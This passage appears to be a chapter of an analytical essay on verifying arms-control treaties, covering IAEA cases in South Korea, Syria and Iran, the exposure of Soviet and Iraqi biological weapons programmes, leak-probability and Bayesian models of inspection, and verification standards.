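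The agency had noticed South Korean publications on laser separation and had asked to visit the laboratory before the protocol applied. It did not get in until late 2003, and could not take environmental samples on that visit. The protocol seems to have changed the government's thinking, since the government would now have to declare the laboratory and inspectors could return with sampling kits.

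This was a notable success for the reforms because the quantity was less than a hundred-thousandth of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. But laser enrichment was already a well-known possibility, and the protocol's list of equipment included it. The scientists had also published related work, which gave the agency a reason to ask about that laboratory.

### Syria's reactor

The IAEA missed a much larger project, Syria's secret reactor near Deir Ezzor. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, but the agency did not learn that it was a suspected reactor until April 2008, when the United States released its intelligence. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was until they obtained photographs from inside.

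The physical model already covered reactors for making plutonium, one of the oldest and best-understood routes to a bomb. Syria had disguised its reactor building and had not accepted the Additional Protocol. Two years earlier, the National Academies had written that hiding plutonium production was practically impossible, partly because satellites can detect a reactor's waste heat. The Syrian reactor was still under construction, so it gave off none.

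Inspectors visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria denied that it had built a reactor and refused further access. In 2011 the agency could say only that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

The investigation progressed again after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2026 inspectors visited Deir Ezzor and a second site identified by the new Syrian authorities, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The agency confirmed that the cooling system was consistent with a reactor, and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that the work at the site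 "validates the long-standing evaluation" (Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, 2026).

The samples from 2008 had suggested the right answer, but it took a change of government to settle the matter. Inspectors may miss an unknown route even if they look for its raw material. The agency took nearly two decades to find this uranium, even though it was a familiar substance in a country already under suspicion.

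South Korea and Syria both used methods that were already in the model, so their cases do not show how well the reforms would work against a method missing from it. They show that familiar methods can also stay hidden when inspectors cannot enter the right building.

### Iran since 2025

The IAEA has this problem in Iran, which stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By the end of that month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to the IAEA's *GOV/2025/53* (2025).

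Inspectors regained access to undamaged sites for a while. Grossi signed an agreement with Iran's foreign minister in September 2025, and by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant still under construction (Newsday). They had not returned to the bombed ones. A new war began on 28 February 2026. The agency's report of 13 November listed a September visit to the Bushehr power plant but no access to other facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

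The agency says it can no longer conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material. Before the 2025 attacks, it calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times what the agency counts as enough for a bomb. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. At the board's next meeting, on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

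One of the missing sites is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency is increasingly concerned about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Diplomats suspect that it is in a tunnel complex, but its exact location and condition remain unconfirmed (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, 2026). Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels but cannot show whether the plant contains uranium, and inspectors cannot take samples until Iran lets them in.

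## Secret biological weapons research and how it came to light

Nuclear inspectors who cannot enter a building can still look for uranium elsewhere, but biological inspectors rarely have such a material to trace, because germs reproduce and the goods needed to grow them are in ordinary use. The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, and a defector did most to expose it. Iraq denied having a programme through four years of inspections ordered by the UN Security Council. Purchase records were the most important evidence in exposing it.

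### Why research is harder to find than production

The convention bans states from developing biological weapons but does not mention research. Scientists can legally study how long anthrax spores survive in air until their work becomes development, and the convention does not define when that happens.

Biological weapons research also looks like ordinary medical research. Vincent Groupe, who wrote the paper on germ warfare for Melman's 1958 study of inspection, found that the two use the same methods, equipment and staff. He thought production would be easier to recognise. Unlike bench research, a plant that handles large amounts of virulent material needs special safety equipment, sterilisers and incinerators, and field trials need big, guarded areas.

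Groupe also warned that sampling could wrongly clear a laboratory. Scientists usually grow a highly virulent strain on a medium developed for that strain, so inspectors who did not know the medium might culture a sample and find nothing. Modern inspectors can identify an organism from the DNA in a sample without growing anything, which largely removes this problem. But they cannot tell from the DNA why the laboratory has the organism.

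Iraq's programme shows that a state may need to build little at the start. According to the United Nations (2005), the biological group worked in existing laboratories at Muthanna, Iraq's chemical weapons complex, where it could use an inhalation chamber and an animal house. In mid-1987 it moved to the forensic research department of a technical centre at Salman Pak. Analysts watching for a new biological institute would not have seen one being built.

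Around 1999, an American experiment called Project Bacchus tested how visible small-scale production of biological weapons would be. A Pentagon team bought ordinary commercial equipment, assembled a working germ plant in the Nevada desert and grew harmless relatives of the anthrax bacterium. The purchases attracted no attention, and a research group would have needed even less equipment.

### When defence looks like attack

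Scientists test a vaccine against inhaled anthrax by exposing animals to a cloud of spores in a sealed chamber. Some animals are left unvaccinated for comparison, and their deaths show what dose kills. A weapon designer needs the same chamber and strain, and much of the same data.

The convention allows protective work, so a government can describe nearly all early research as defence. In August 1991 Iraq told the first team of biological inspectors that it had done some military research, but only for defence.

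Honest governments face the same difficulty. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed Project Bacchus and two other secret American projects. In one, the CIA had copies of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested. In the other, the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it. Officials said all three projects were defensive and legal, although government lawyers had disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal. If American inspectors had found the same projects in Russia, they would probably have reported a violation.

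Inspectors can look for features that a defensive purpose does not explain, such as tonnes of agent, filled munitions or large reserves of production capacity, but these appear late in a programme. While a programme is still at the research stage, inspectors may have to judge it by what its scientists say and whether their government had declared it.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1974, two years after signing the convention. Officially it was a civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs, and some of its plants did make them. The defence ministry paid for its secret work, which included weapons based on plague, anthrax and smallpox and attempts to breed bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until 1992, later estimated that it had more than 30,000 staff at about 40 sites, including people who made ordinary medicines.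 The army also had its own biological laboratories.

In April 1979, one of the Soviet army's plants caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Anthrax occurs in livestock in the region, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible. Meselson was finally able to take a team to the city in 1992.

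The team interviewed the victims' families and plotted where each victim had been during the day on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military compound to the edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages up to 50 kilometres further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Infected meat would not have caused deaths along the path of the wind. Local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had breathed in the spores.

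Meselson's team estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores. The outbreak was a very strong signature, and American officials had suspected an accident at a weapons plant since early 1980. Settling the question still took 13 years and a change of government. Even then, the evidence concerned one military compound and revealed nothing about Biopreparat.

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Western analysts already suspected several Soviet military sites, but they learned from him how large the biological weapons programme was and how much of it was hidden in a civilian organisation.

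After Britain and the United States complained privately, the Soviet Union let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors saw chambers for testing clouds of germs, and far more capacity than vaccine research seemed to need. At an institute in Siberia, a scientist mentioned working with smallpox virus, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow, but senior staff then denied that this work took place. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they had found no weapons, and their hosts maintained that all the work was for defence. The visitors had known where to go and what to ask because of Pasechnik's account. Without it, they might have taken the sites for part of a large and secretive drug industry.

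Alibek joined the Soviet team that visited American sites in December 1991. He later wrote that he found no weapons programme there and that his superiors wanted him to report one. He left for the United States in 1992 and described Biopreparat, where he had held a more senior position than Pasechnik.

In the same year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, an arrangement known as the trilateral process. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* counts it among the ad hoc inspections that states have arranged without a treaty's detailed legal rules. Teams visited several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994 and confirmed that some had been built to produce germs on a huge scale. The process then broke down over access to military laboratories. As far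 as is publicly known, foreign inspectors have never examined the army's main biological institutes. Russia's official account of its past programme left out much of what the two defectors had described.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

After the Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM's inspectors were suspicious of Al Hakam, an isolated plant that Iraq said made protein for animal feed, but for three years they could not show that it had any other purpose.

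In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraqi biology and tried to draw up a material balance of equipment and growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria (FAS). A material balance compares what a country has acquired with what it has used and what is left:

unexplained amount = imports − credible use − remaining stock

An Iraqi state import agency bought 39 tonnes of culture medium for the health ministry, in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, according to the Middle East Policy Council. Iraq said that hospitals needed it to diagnose diseases. At a typical 40 grams of powder per litre and 20 millilitres per dish, 39 tonnes would fill nearly 50 million culture dishes, in a country of about 18 million people.

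Inspectors found 22 of the 39 tonnes of medium unused, which left 17 tonnes missing, although The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts the missing amount at about 20. They rejected the claim that the medium was for hospitals because the quantities and types did not suit diagnostic work. Even 17 tonnes would have made roughly 400,000 litres of culture, which suggested an industrial plant, and some equipment at Al Hakam had design features that made no sense for producing animal feed. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes UNSCOM's assessment that Iraq's biological declarations at the time were "fundamentally wrong".

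UNSCOM confronted Iraq with these figures. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that between 1988 and 1991 it had used the medium to produce large quantities of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by bacteria. It still denied putting either into weapons (UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*).

The method worked even though the inspectors did not know which germs Iraq had grown. They needed to know only that someone had grown germs in very large quantities. They did have a good idea of the kind of weapon involved, because the coalition armies had feared anthrax and botulinum toxin during the war. But the balance would have shown the same gap for a bacterium that nobody had ever considered as a weapon.

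The method suited Iraq because the country had little biotechnology, and so no large legitimate demand that could hide the purchases. Iraq was also under sanctions and inspection, and foreign governments and companies were willing to help. The Independent reported in 1995 that information from Iraq's former suppliers had helped UNSCOM. In a country with a big vaccine industry, 17 tonnes might have passed as waste or poor bookkeeping.

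Research alone would have left a much smaller gap. A laboratory using 50 kilograms of medium a year would take ten years to use half a tonne, little more than 1 per cent of Iraq's imports. An error of that size in the hospitals' records would have concealed it. The balance exposed Iraq because the country had moved from research to mass production.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq had already admitted the biological programme five weeks earlier, but his defection led it to admit also that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and had run weapon trials since 1987.

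Kamel's flight had much of its effect because Iraq's leaders feared what he would say. Within weeks they withdrew their latest declaration, admitted the weapons and led inspectors to a farm where they said Kamel had hidden documents. There were more than a million pages on all the weapons programmes, but only about 200 documents dealt with biology, and many of those were reprints from foreign scientific journals. UNSCOM judged in its final report, circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), that the biology documents added little to its understanding of the biological programme.

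Inspectors could then check the new account against physical evidence. Iraq declared that it had filled five missile warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. In 1998 laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven warheads. Iraq then suggested that the numbers had been the other way round, 16 with anthrax and five with toxin, but offered no documents to support this.

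UNSCOM never completed the balance that had exposed the programme. It wrote in its final report that in biology there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance", because it could confirm neither production nor destruction. Iraq declared 340 litres of the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens*, but the missing quantity of a single nutrient would have been enough for more than 7,500. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, from a US congressional report on pre-war intelligence, cites an UNSCOM estimate that Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted.

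Such gaps show that an account is unreliable, but they do not show that the missing material still exists. In 1995, Kamel told UNSCOM's chairman in Amman that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began (Iraq Inquiry). Inspectors had no way to confirm this at the time, and Kamel had spent years running the programmes they were investigating. He was apparently right, since American teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stocks.

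### How likely is it that someone talks?

A programme that hides its buildings and purchases still has to employ people. Suppose that each of *N* people has a small chance *p* per year of disclosing the secret, and that they act independently. The chance that nobody talks in *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), which for small *p* is very nearly exp(−*pNt*). The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore

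P = 1 − exp(−*pNt*)

*p* is hard to estimate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three American scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, bad forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld treatment from black men with syphilis. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that by then the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. The surveillance programme, with 30,000 people and six years, gave the lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave an estimate 60 times higher.

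Applied to secret programmes of three sizes over ten years, the two rates give very different results:

| People who know | Chance of disclosure at 4 per million | Chance of disclosure at 245 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 11% | over 99% |
| 27,000 | 66% | almost 100% |

The figure of 27,000 is a little below Alibek's estimate for Biopreparat. Grimes uses a slightly different formula, which gives 64 per cent instead of 66.

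In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that all three scandals in the sample came to light. Nobody can count the secrets people have kept, and leaving them out makes *p* look too high. He also points out that Grimes counted whole institutions, although far fewer than 30,000 people at the National Security Agency can have known the full extent of the surveillance. Counting the others makes *p* look too low for those who did know. Nobody knows which error is larger. The Tuskegee case hardly fits, because the doctors had published their results in medical journals.

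Statisticians also criticised the mathematics. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one pointed out that standard methods already existed for risks that change over time. When a group of conspirators shrinks, Grimes's original curves show the total chance of exposure falling after some years, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk year by year instead. The error does not affect the simple formula for a group of constant size, but Little Atoms questioned whether a person's chance of leaking stays constant, since some secrets matter less over time.

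The assumption that people leak independently of one another is the weakest one for a weapons programme, because everyone in it lives under the same police and hears the same propaganda. Suppose there is an even chance that fear keeps all 27,000 people silent, and an even chance that each person has an 8 in a million chance of leaking each year. The average annual rate is still 4 in a million per person, but the chance of a disclosure within ten years falls from 66 to 44 per cent.

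### The model against the two programmes

At Grimes's lower rate, a group of 27,000 people would produce its first disclosure after about nine years on average. Biopreparat had been running for 15 years when Pasechnik defected. Under the model, there is a 20 per cent chance of no disclosure in that time, so the timing of his defection is not surprising.

The test is weak, however, because most of Biopreparat's employees probably did not know what their work was for. Melman noted that even ordinary firms often have people work on parts without telling them what the finished product is, and that the wartime atomic bomb project used this method extensively. If only 3,000 people at Biopreparat understood its purpose, the chance of a disclosure within 15 years was about 16 per cent. One defection after 15 years is reasonably consistent with either figure.

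Iraq's biological programme was much smaller. If 200 people knew about it, the model gives a less than 1 per cent chance of a leak over ten years. According to the public record, the first breakthrough came from purchase records, not from an informer. This is consistent with the model, but the model does not account for evidence held by outsiders. The foreign companies that sold Iraq the growth medium were not party to the secret and so would not be counted in *N*, yet their records helped to reveal it.

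Grimes's lower rate is one in 250,000, a fifth of the rate assumed earlier for Iraq's nuclear programme. Using it reduces the estimated chance of disclosure there from 86 to 33 per cent. At that rate, it is not surprising that the calutrons stayed secret until after the war.

The model also gives everyone equal weight, but Pasechnik ran an institute, Alibek was second in command of the whole organisation, and Kamel had supervised all of Iraq's weapons programmes. Each could describe more than hundreds of technicians could have. Their reasons for leaving also fit poorly with the model's constant yearly risk. Alibek left soon after the Soviet state collapsed, and Kamel left after a quarrel within the ruling family. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain much by leaving. By this account,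 disclosures should cluster in periods when a regime is weak or divided. An inspectorate cannot plan for such periods, but it can try to change what people lose or gain by talking.

### Making disclosure part of verification

Melman proposed to do this deliberately, under the name "inspection by the people". A treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations to the international inspectorate, which would protect informants and help them leave the country if necessary. The inspectorate would also tell the public what to look for, such as unusual accidents or unexplained work in a university workshop. To make sure that reports could reach it, it would constantly post letters to itself from all over the country and investigate if any failed to arrive.

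In the late 1950s, pollsters asked people in six countries whether they would report a secret attempt in their own country to make forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan. Such answers are a poor guide to what people would do at the risk of prison. There was no poll in the Soviet Union, and Melman accepted that inspectors there might get little help from the public.

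Melman's own study suggests that a legal duty to report may achieve little where people believe the weapons protect them. For about 20 years before Israel's independence, an underground army in British-ruled Palestine ran a network of secret arms workshops. The British found no more than 1 per cent of the illegal arms, and the network's leaders told Melman that they knew of no proven informer. Most of the Jewish population supported the work and would have regarded informing as treachery.

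Governments have also punished people who disclosed violations. In 1931 a German court convicted Carl von Ossietzky, the editor of a weekly magazine, of treason for publishing an article about Germany's secret air force. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov told a Moscow newspaper about the nerve agents later known as Novichok. The Russian authorities arrested him and dropped the case in 1994. Negotiators had finished the Chemical Weapons Convention shortly before his disclosure and had not listed the agents in it. States began signing it in January 1993, while his case was still open. No inspectorate yet existed with a duty to follow up what he said.

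An inspectorate that invites reports will also receive false ones. An Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile germ laboratories that did not exist, and the United States presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003 as part of its case for war. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. The same presentation included satellite images of supposed decontamination trucks. According to the Arms Control Association, these were probably water trucks that inspectors had already seen up close at the site. Inspectors therefore need the right to visit the places an informant names, so they can confirm true reports and dismiss false ones before governments act on them.

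Protection would help most against large programmes. If it doubled the lower of Grimes's rates, the chance of exposing a programme of 27,000 people within ten years would rise from 66 to 88 per cent. For a laboratory of 200, it would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. For an even chance of exposing that laboratory, protection would have to multiply the rate by about 87, which is more than the ratio between Grimes's highest and lowest estimates. A team of 20 that had automated most of its research would require an even larger increase.

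## What a clean inspection proves

Iraq passed its regular nuclear inspections in the late 1980s while it was testing calutrons in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors' reports were mostly right about the rooms they visited but were a poor guide to nuclear work elsewhere in Iraq. How much a clean inspection (one that finds no violation) should reassure anyone depends on which violations it could have found.

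### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Bayes' rule gives the size of the reassurance. It revises a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(violation | clean) = P(clean | violation) × P(violation) / P(clean)

Suppose that before the inspection there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is violating a treaty. Half of violations take forms the inspectors know, and the inspectors catch 90 per cent of these and none of the rest. An honest state always passes.

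Of 1,000 such states, 100 would be cheating, 50 in known ways and 50 in unknown ways. Inspectors would catch 45 of those cheating in known ways and none of the others, so 955 states would pass, including 55 that are cheating. After a clean inspection, the chance that a state is cheating is therefore 55/955, or about 5.8 per cent.

Better instruments hardly improve on this. If inspectors caught every violation of a known form, 950 states would pass and 50 of them, about 5.3 per cent, would be cheating. If inspectors instead knew every form but still caught only 90 per cent of violations, 910 states would pass and 10 of them, about 1.1 per cent, would be cheating.

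The 5.3 per cent is a floor. If *p* is the chance of a violation beforehand and *u* is the share of violations that take unknown forms, it equals

*pu* / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

Repeating the inspection does not get below the floor either, because the second team misses the same unknown forms as the first. The height of the floor depends heavily on *u*:

| Share of violations in unknown forms | Chance of a violation after a clean inspection, if inspectors catch 90% of known forms | The same, if they catch all known forms |
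|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

An inspectorate that starts at 50 per cent would therefore gain more from halving the unknown share than from perfecting its instruments. However, nobody can measure that share, because a historian can count the discovered violations that used an unexpected route but not the violations nobody discovered. Any figure for *u* is a judgement, and two analysts could reasonably choose 10 and 90 per cent. AI developers make the same kind of judgement when they say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

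The share of violations that take unknown forms also changes with the inspections, because violators will avoid what they know inspectors can detect. Suppose inspectors become able to detect every violation of a known form, and violators respond by switching to unknown forms until those make up 80 per cent of violations. If nobody gives up cheating because it has become harder, the chance of a violation after a clean inspection would then be 80/980, or about 8.2 per cent, which is higher than before detection improved.

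But inspectors sometimes catch an unknown form. In 1991 the first team at Tarmiya saw that Iraq's account of the site was false before it knew what the site was for. If inspectors caught even a fifth of unknown forms this way, and still caught 90 per cent of known ones, the chance of a violation after a clean inspection would fall to 45/945, or about 4.8 per cent. Perfect instruments for known forms would reduce it less if inspectors still missed every unknown form.

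Where a treaty specifies both the weapon and the place, *u* is small and finding nothing can be strong evidence that the weapon is absent. Podvig and colleagues think that inspectors could give a high degree of assurance that a given territory or class of missile has no nuclear weapons, although no such withdrawal of weapons has yet been fully and directly verified. The Arms Control Association holds that inspections can never prove that something is absent, and that a single visit covers only one place at one time. The two positions are compatible because the remaining doubt depends on the scope of the search. It can be very small after a search of one base for one kind of object, but some always remains after a search of a whole country for anything forbidden.

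### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Governments can also make the opposite error and see a weapon where there is none. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, when the United States was preparing for war and maintained that Iraq still had banned weapons. A new commission, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA covered nuclear work. The inspectors worried about gaps in Iraq's records, aluminium tubes and reports of mobile laboratories.

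An Iraqi air force document revealed the largest gap. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while the document recorded 13,000. The missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq's latest declaration also omitted about 650 kilograms of growth medium, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Blix said that his commission presumed neither that Iraq possessed banned weapons nor that it had none. Less than three weeks later, Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, said of the 1,000 tonnes, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

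Bayes' rule supports his caution. Iraq said it destroyed its remaining stocks in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present. A country that did this in haste would probably have poor records, and so would a country hiding the weapons. Suppose the gap would appear in 95 per cent of cases where the stock still exists and 80 per cent of cases where it does not. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the stock still exists should then raise that only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent.

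Iraq made its claim harder to believe by lying about the details. It told UNSCOM, the earlier commission, that 15 special missile warheads reached Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and that it destroyed them there the next day. It produced a document to support this. Aerial photographs from 9 July showed no warheads at the site and no sign of destruction. The photographs proved that Iraq had given a false time and place, but they did not show whether it had destroyed the warheads somewhere else. Other Iraqi accounts turned out to be correct.

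Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of strong aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across and made to fine tolerances. Export control lists covered such tubes because they could serve as centrifuge rotors, but the match left their purpose ambiguous. American officials concluded that Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium, while Iraq said they were for rockets. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency's specialists traced the design back to before 1987, when Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets to copy them. Committees later changed the tolerances several times to improve the rocket. The agency concluded in March 2003 that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. It also found that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

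The report of mobile laboratories was harder to test. It came mainly from Curveball, the engineer whose story later proved to be invented. The claim, as summarised by Iraq Survey Group (2004), was that Iraq had built seven mobile production units designed to evade UN inspectors, and that three had begun making biological agents. The allegation therefore included a reason why inspectors would find nothing, which raised *u* in the calculation above and made each clean inspection weaker evidence. Inspectors followed it up as well as they could. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, reported that by early March they had found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no forbidden work. He wanted random checks on road traffic and said he would need more staff for them.

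By mid-February UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. It had found a few empty chemical warheads and, in a private house, documents mostly about laser enrichment. It also established that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and by 7 March it had supervised the destruction of 34 of these missiles. These finds matter because a team unable to find anything would also have reported no hidden stocks. Also on 7 March, the IAEA reported after 218 inspections that there was "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix estimated that the remaining questions would take months to resolve. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

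### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

The United States then sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, to search the country. It had free access and could question captured officials. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found only a small number of old, abandoned munitions. The group's *Nuclear* also dates the end of the nuclear programme to 1991. The group found no evidence of mobile production units, and judged that two trailers captured in 2003 were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

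The group concluded that the rocket programme best explained the tubes. A former head of the centrifuge programme said that he would have hesitated "a million times" before scaling a centrifuge to a different size. But some details remained unexplained. Drawings showed that earlier rockets had used tubes of a lower standard, and in the months before the war Iraq was accepting cruder tubes made in Iraq. The group attributed the continued demand for better tubes partly to bureaucratic momentum. An analyst who treated every unexplained detail as a sign of a weapon could still have found one after the investigation.

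Some of the inspectors' suspicions about the past were right. A former worker told the Iraq Survey Group that before 1991 Iraq had made much more anthrax than it declared, using about 550 kilograms of growth medium that it later reported as lost. Iraq's account was therefore false, as UNSCOM had thought, but there was no hidden stock in 2003. The suspicion about Iraq's intentions also had some basis, since the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran.

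Charles Duelfer, who led this search when it reported in 2004, told the US Senate that he still could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, although he judged that there were no such stocks (RFE/RL).

The Arms Control Association points out that the Survey Group, with more time and better access, reached essentially the same result as the UN inspectors, and argues that criticism of the inspectors was unjustified. This is fair, although the inspectors had not claimed to have settled the matter. Part of the disagreement in early 2003 came from how likely each side already thought it was that Iraq had weapons. Under the earlier assumption that half of all violations take unknown forms, a government that was 80 per cent sure Iraq had weapons would still have been 69 per cent sure after a clean inspection.

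But most of the alleged weapons were of known kinds, such as anthrax, nerve agents and centrifuges. If inspectors could have caught 90 per cent of violations, the same government should have lowered its estimate to 29 per cent. To stay near 70 per cent, it had to believe that Iraq was hiding familiar weapons in ways inspectors could not detect. The main support for that belief was intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

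### Yellow rain

American officials had earlier accused the Soviet Union of using a weapon that nobody had foreseen. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies had used mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds, in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by sickness and death. The key evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which an American laboratory had found unusual levels of the toxins.

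Other laboratories, including those of the US Army and the British government, tested many more samples and could not confirm the result. Under the microscope, the yellow spots were mostly pollen with its contents digested. Matthew Meselson, who later led the Sverdlovsk investigation, and several colleagues proposed that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which can leave their nests in huge swarms and defecate together. In 1984 members of his group were caught in a shower of bee droppings in Thailand.

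Some American officials had suggested that the attackers mixed pollen into the poison to help it reach the lungs. An investigator who assumes an unknown weapon can explain almost any finding this way, because nobody can say what the weapon should not contain. There were also no good figures for how much of these toxins occurs naturally in the region, where moulds grow on stored food, so a laboratory could report a high reading but could not say how unusual it was.

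UN investigators who went to the region could neither prove the allegation nor dismiss all of it. The United States has never formally withdrawn it, and a few researchers still argue that some of the refugees' illnesses need another explanation. Most scientists who have studied the samples accept the bee explanation for the yellow spots, but that explanation does not rule out a chemical attack in Laos.

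### How much doubt is acceptable

The usual American standard is that verification should detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. The Carter administration called this "adequate" verification when it defended an arms treaty in 1979. President Reagan's officials demanded "effective" verification, but according to the Arms Control Association they never made the difference clear. In 1988 Paul Nitze similarly defined effective verification as the United States detecting a significant violation early enough to deny the other side any benefit.

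The standard compares three periods:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the cheating matters

Suppose a state secretly adds 50 warheads a year to the 1,550 that New START allowed, and its rival thinks that an extra 300 would be dangerous. The state would need six years to add that many. If the rival needs two years to load stored warheads onto its own missiles, inspectors have four years in which to notice. Even a 30 per cent chance of detection each year would give them about a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of detecting the build-up in that time. Inspectors have much less time to detect diverted plutonium, because a state could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within weeks. The IAEA therefore aims to detect its diversion within about a month.

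Nobody can say how long these periods would be for an unanticipated weapon. By the military measures of 1940, such as numbers of divisions and bombers, two atomic bombs in a warehouse would have looked insignificant. The standard works for large arsenals of known weapons because a small amount of cheating has little effect, but this may not be true of a new kind of weapon.

Governments also bargain over how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared espionage, and told one American envoy that he sounded like a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Moscow offered three inspections a year, and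 Washington asked for seven, down from 20. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and both reflected political judgements about acceptable uncertainty.

An invented example illustrates the difference between quotas of three and seven inspections. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one is a secret test, three inspections have a 3 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 7 per cent chance. If ten are tests, the chance of finding at least one is about 27 per cent with three inspections and 53 per cent with seven. In practice, inspectors would do better by going first to the most suspicious tremors. Neither quota would have made detection close to certain, but seven inspections might have made a series of secret tests too risky.

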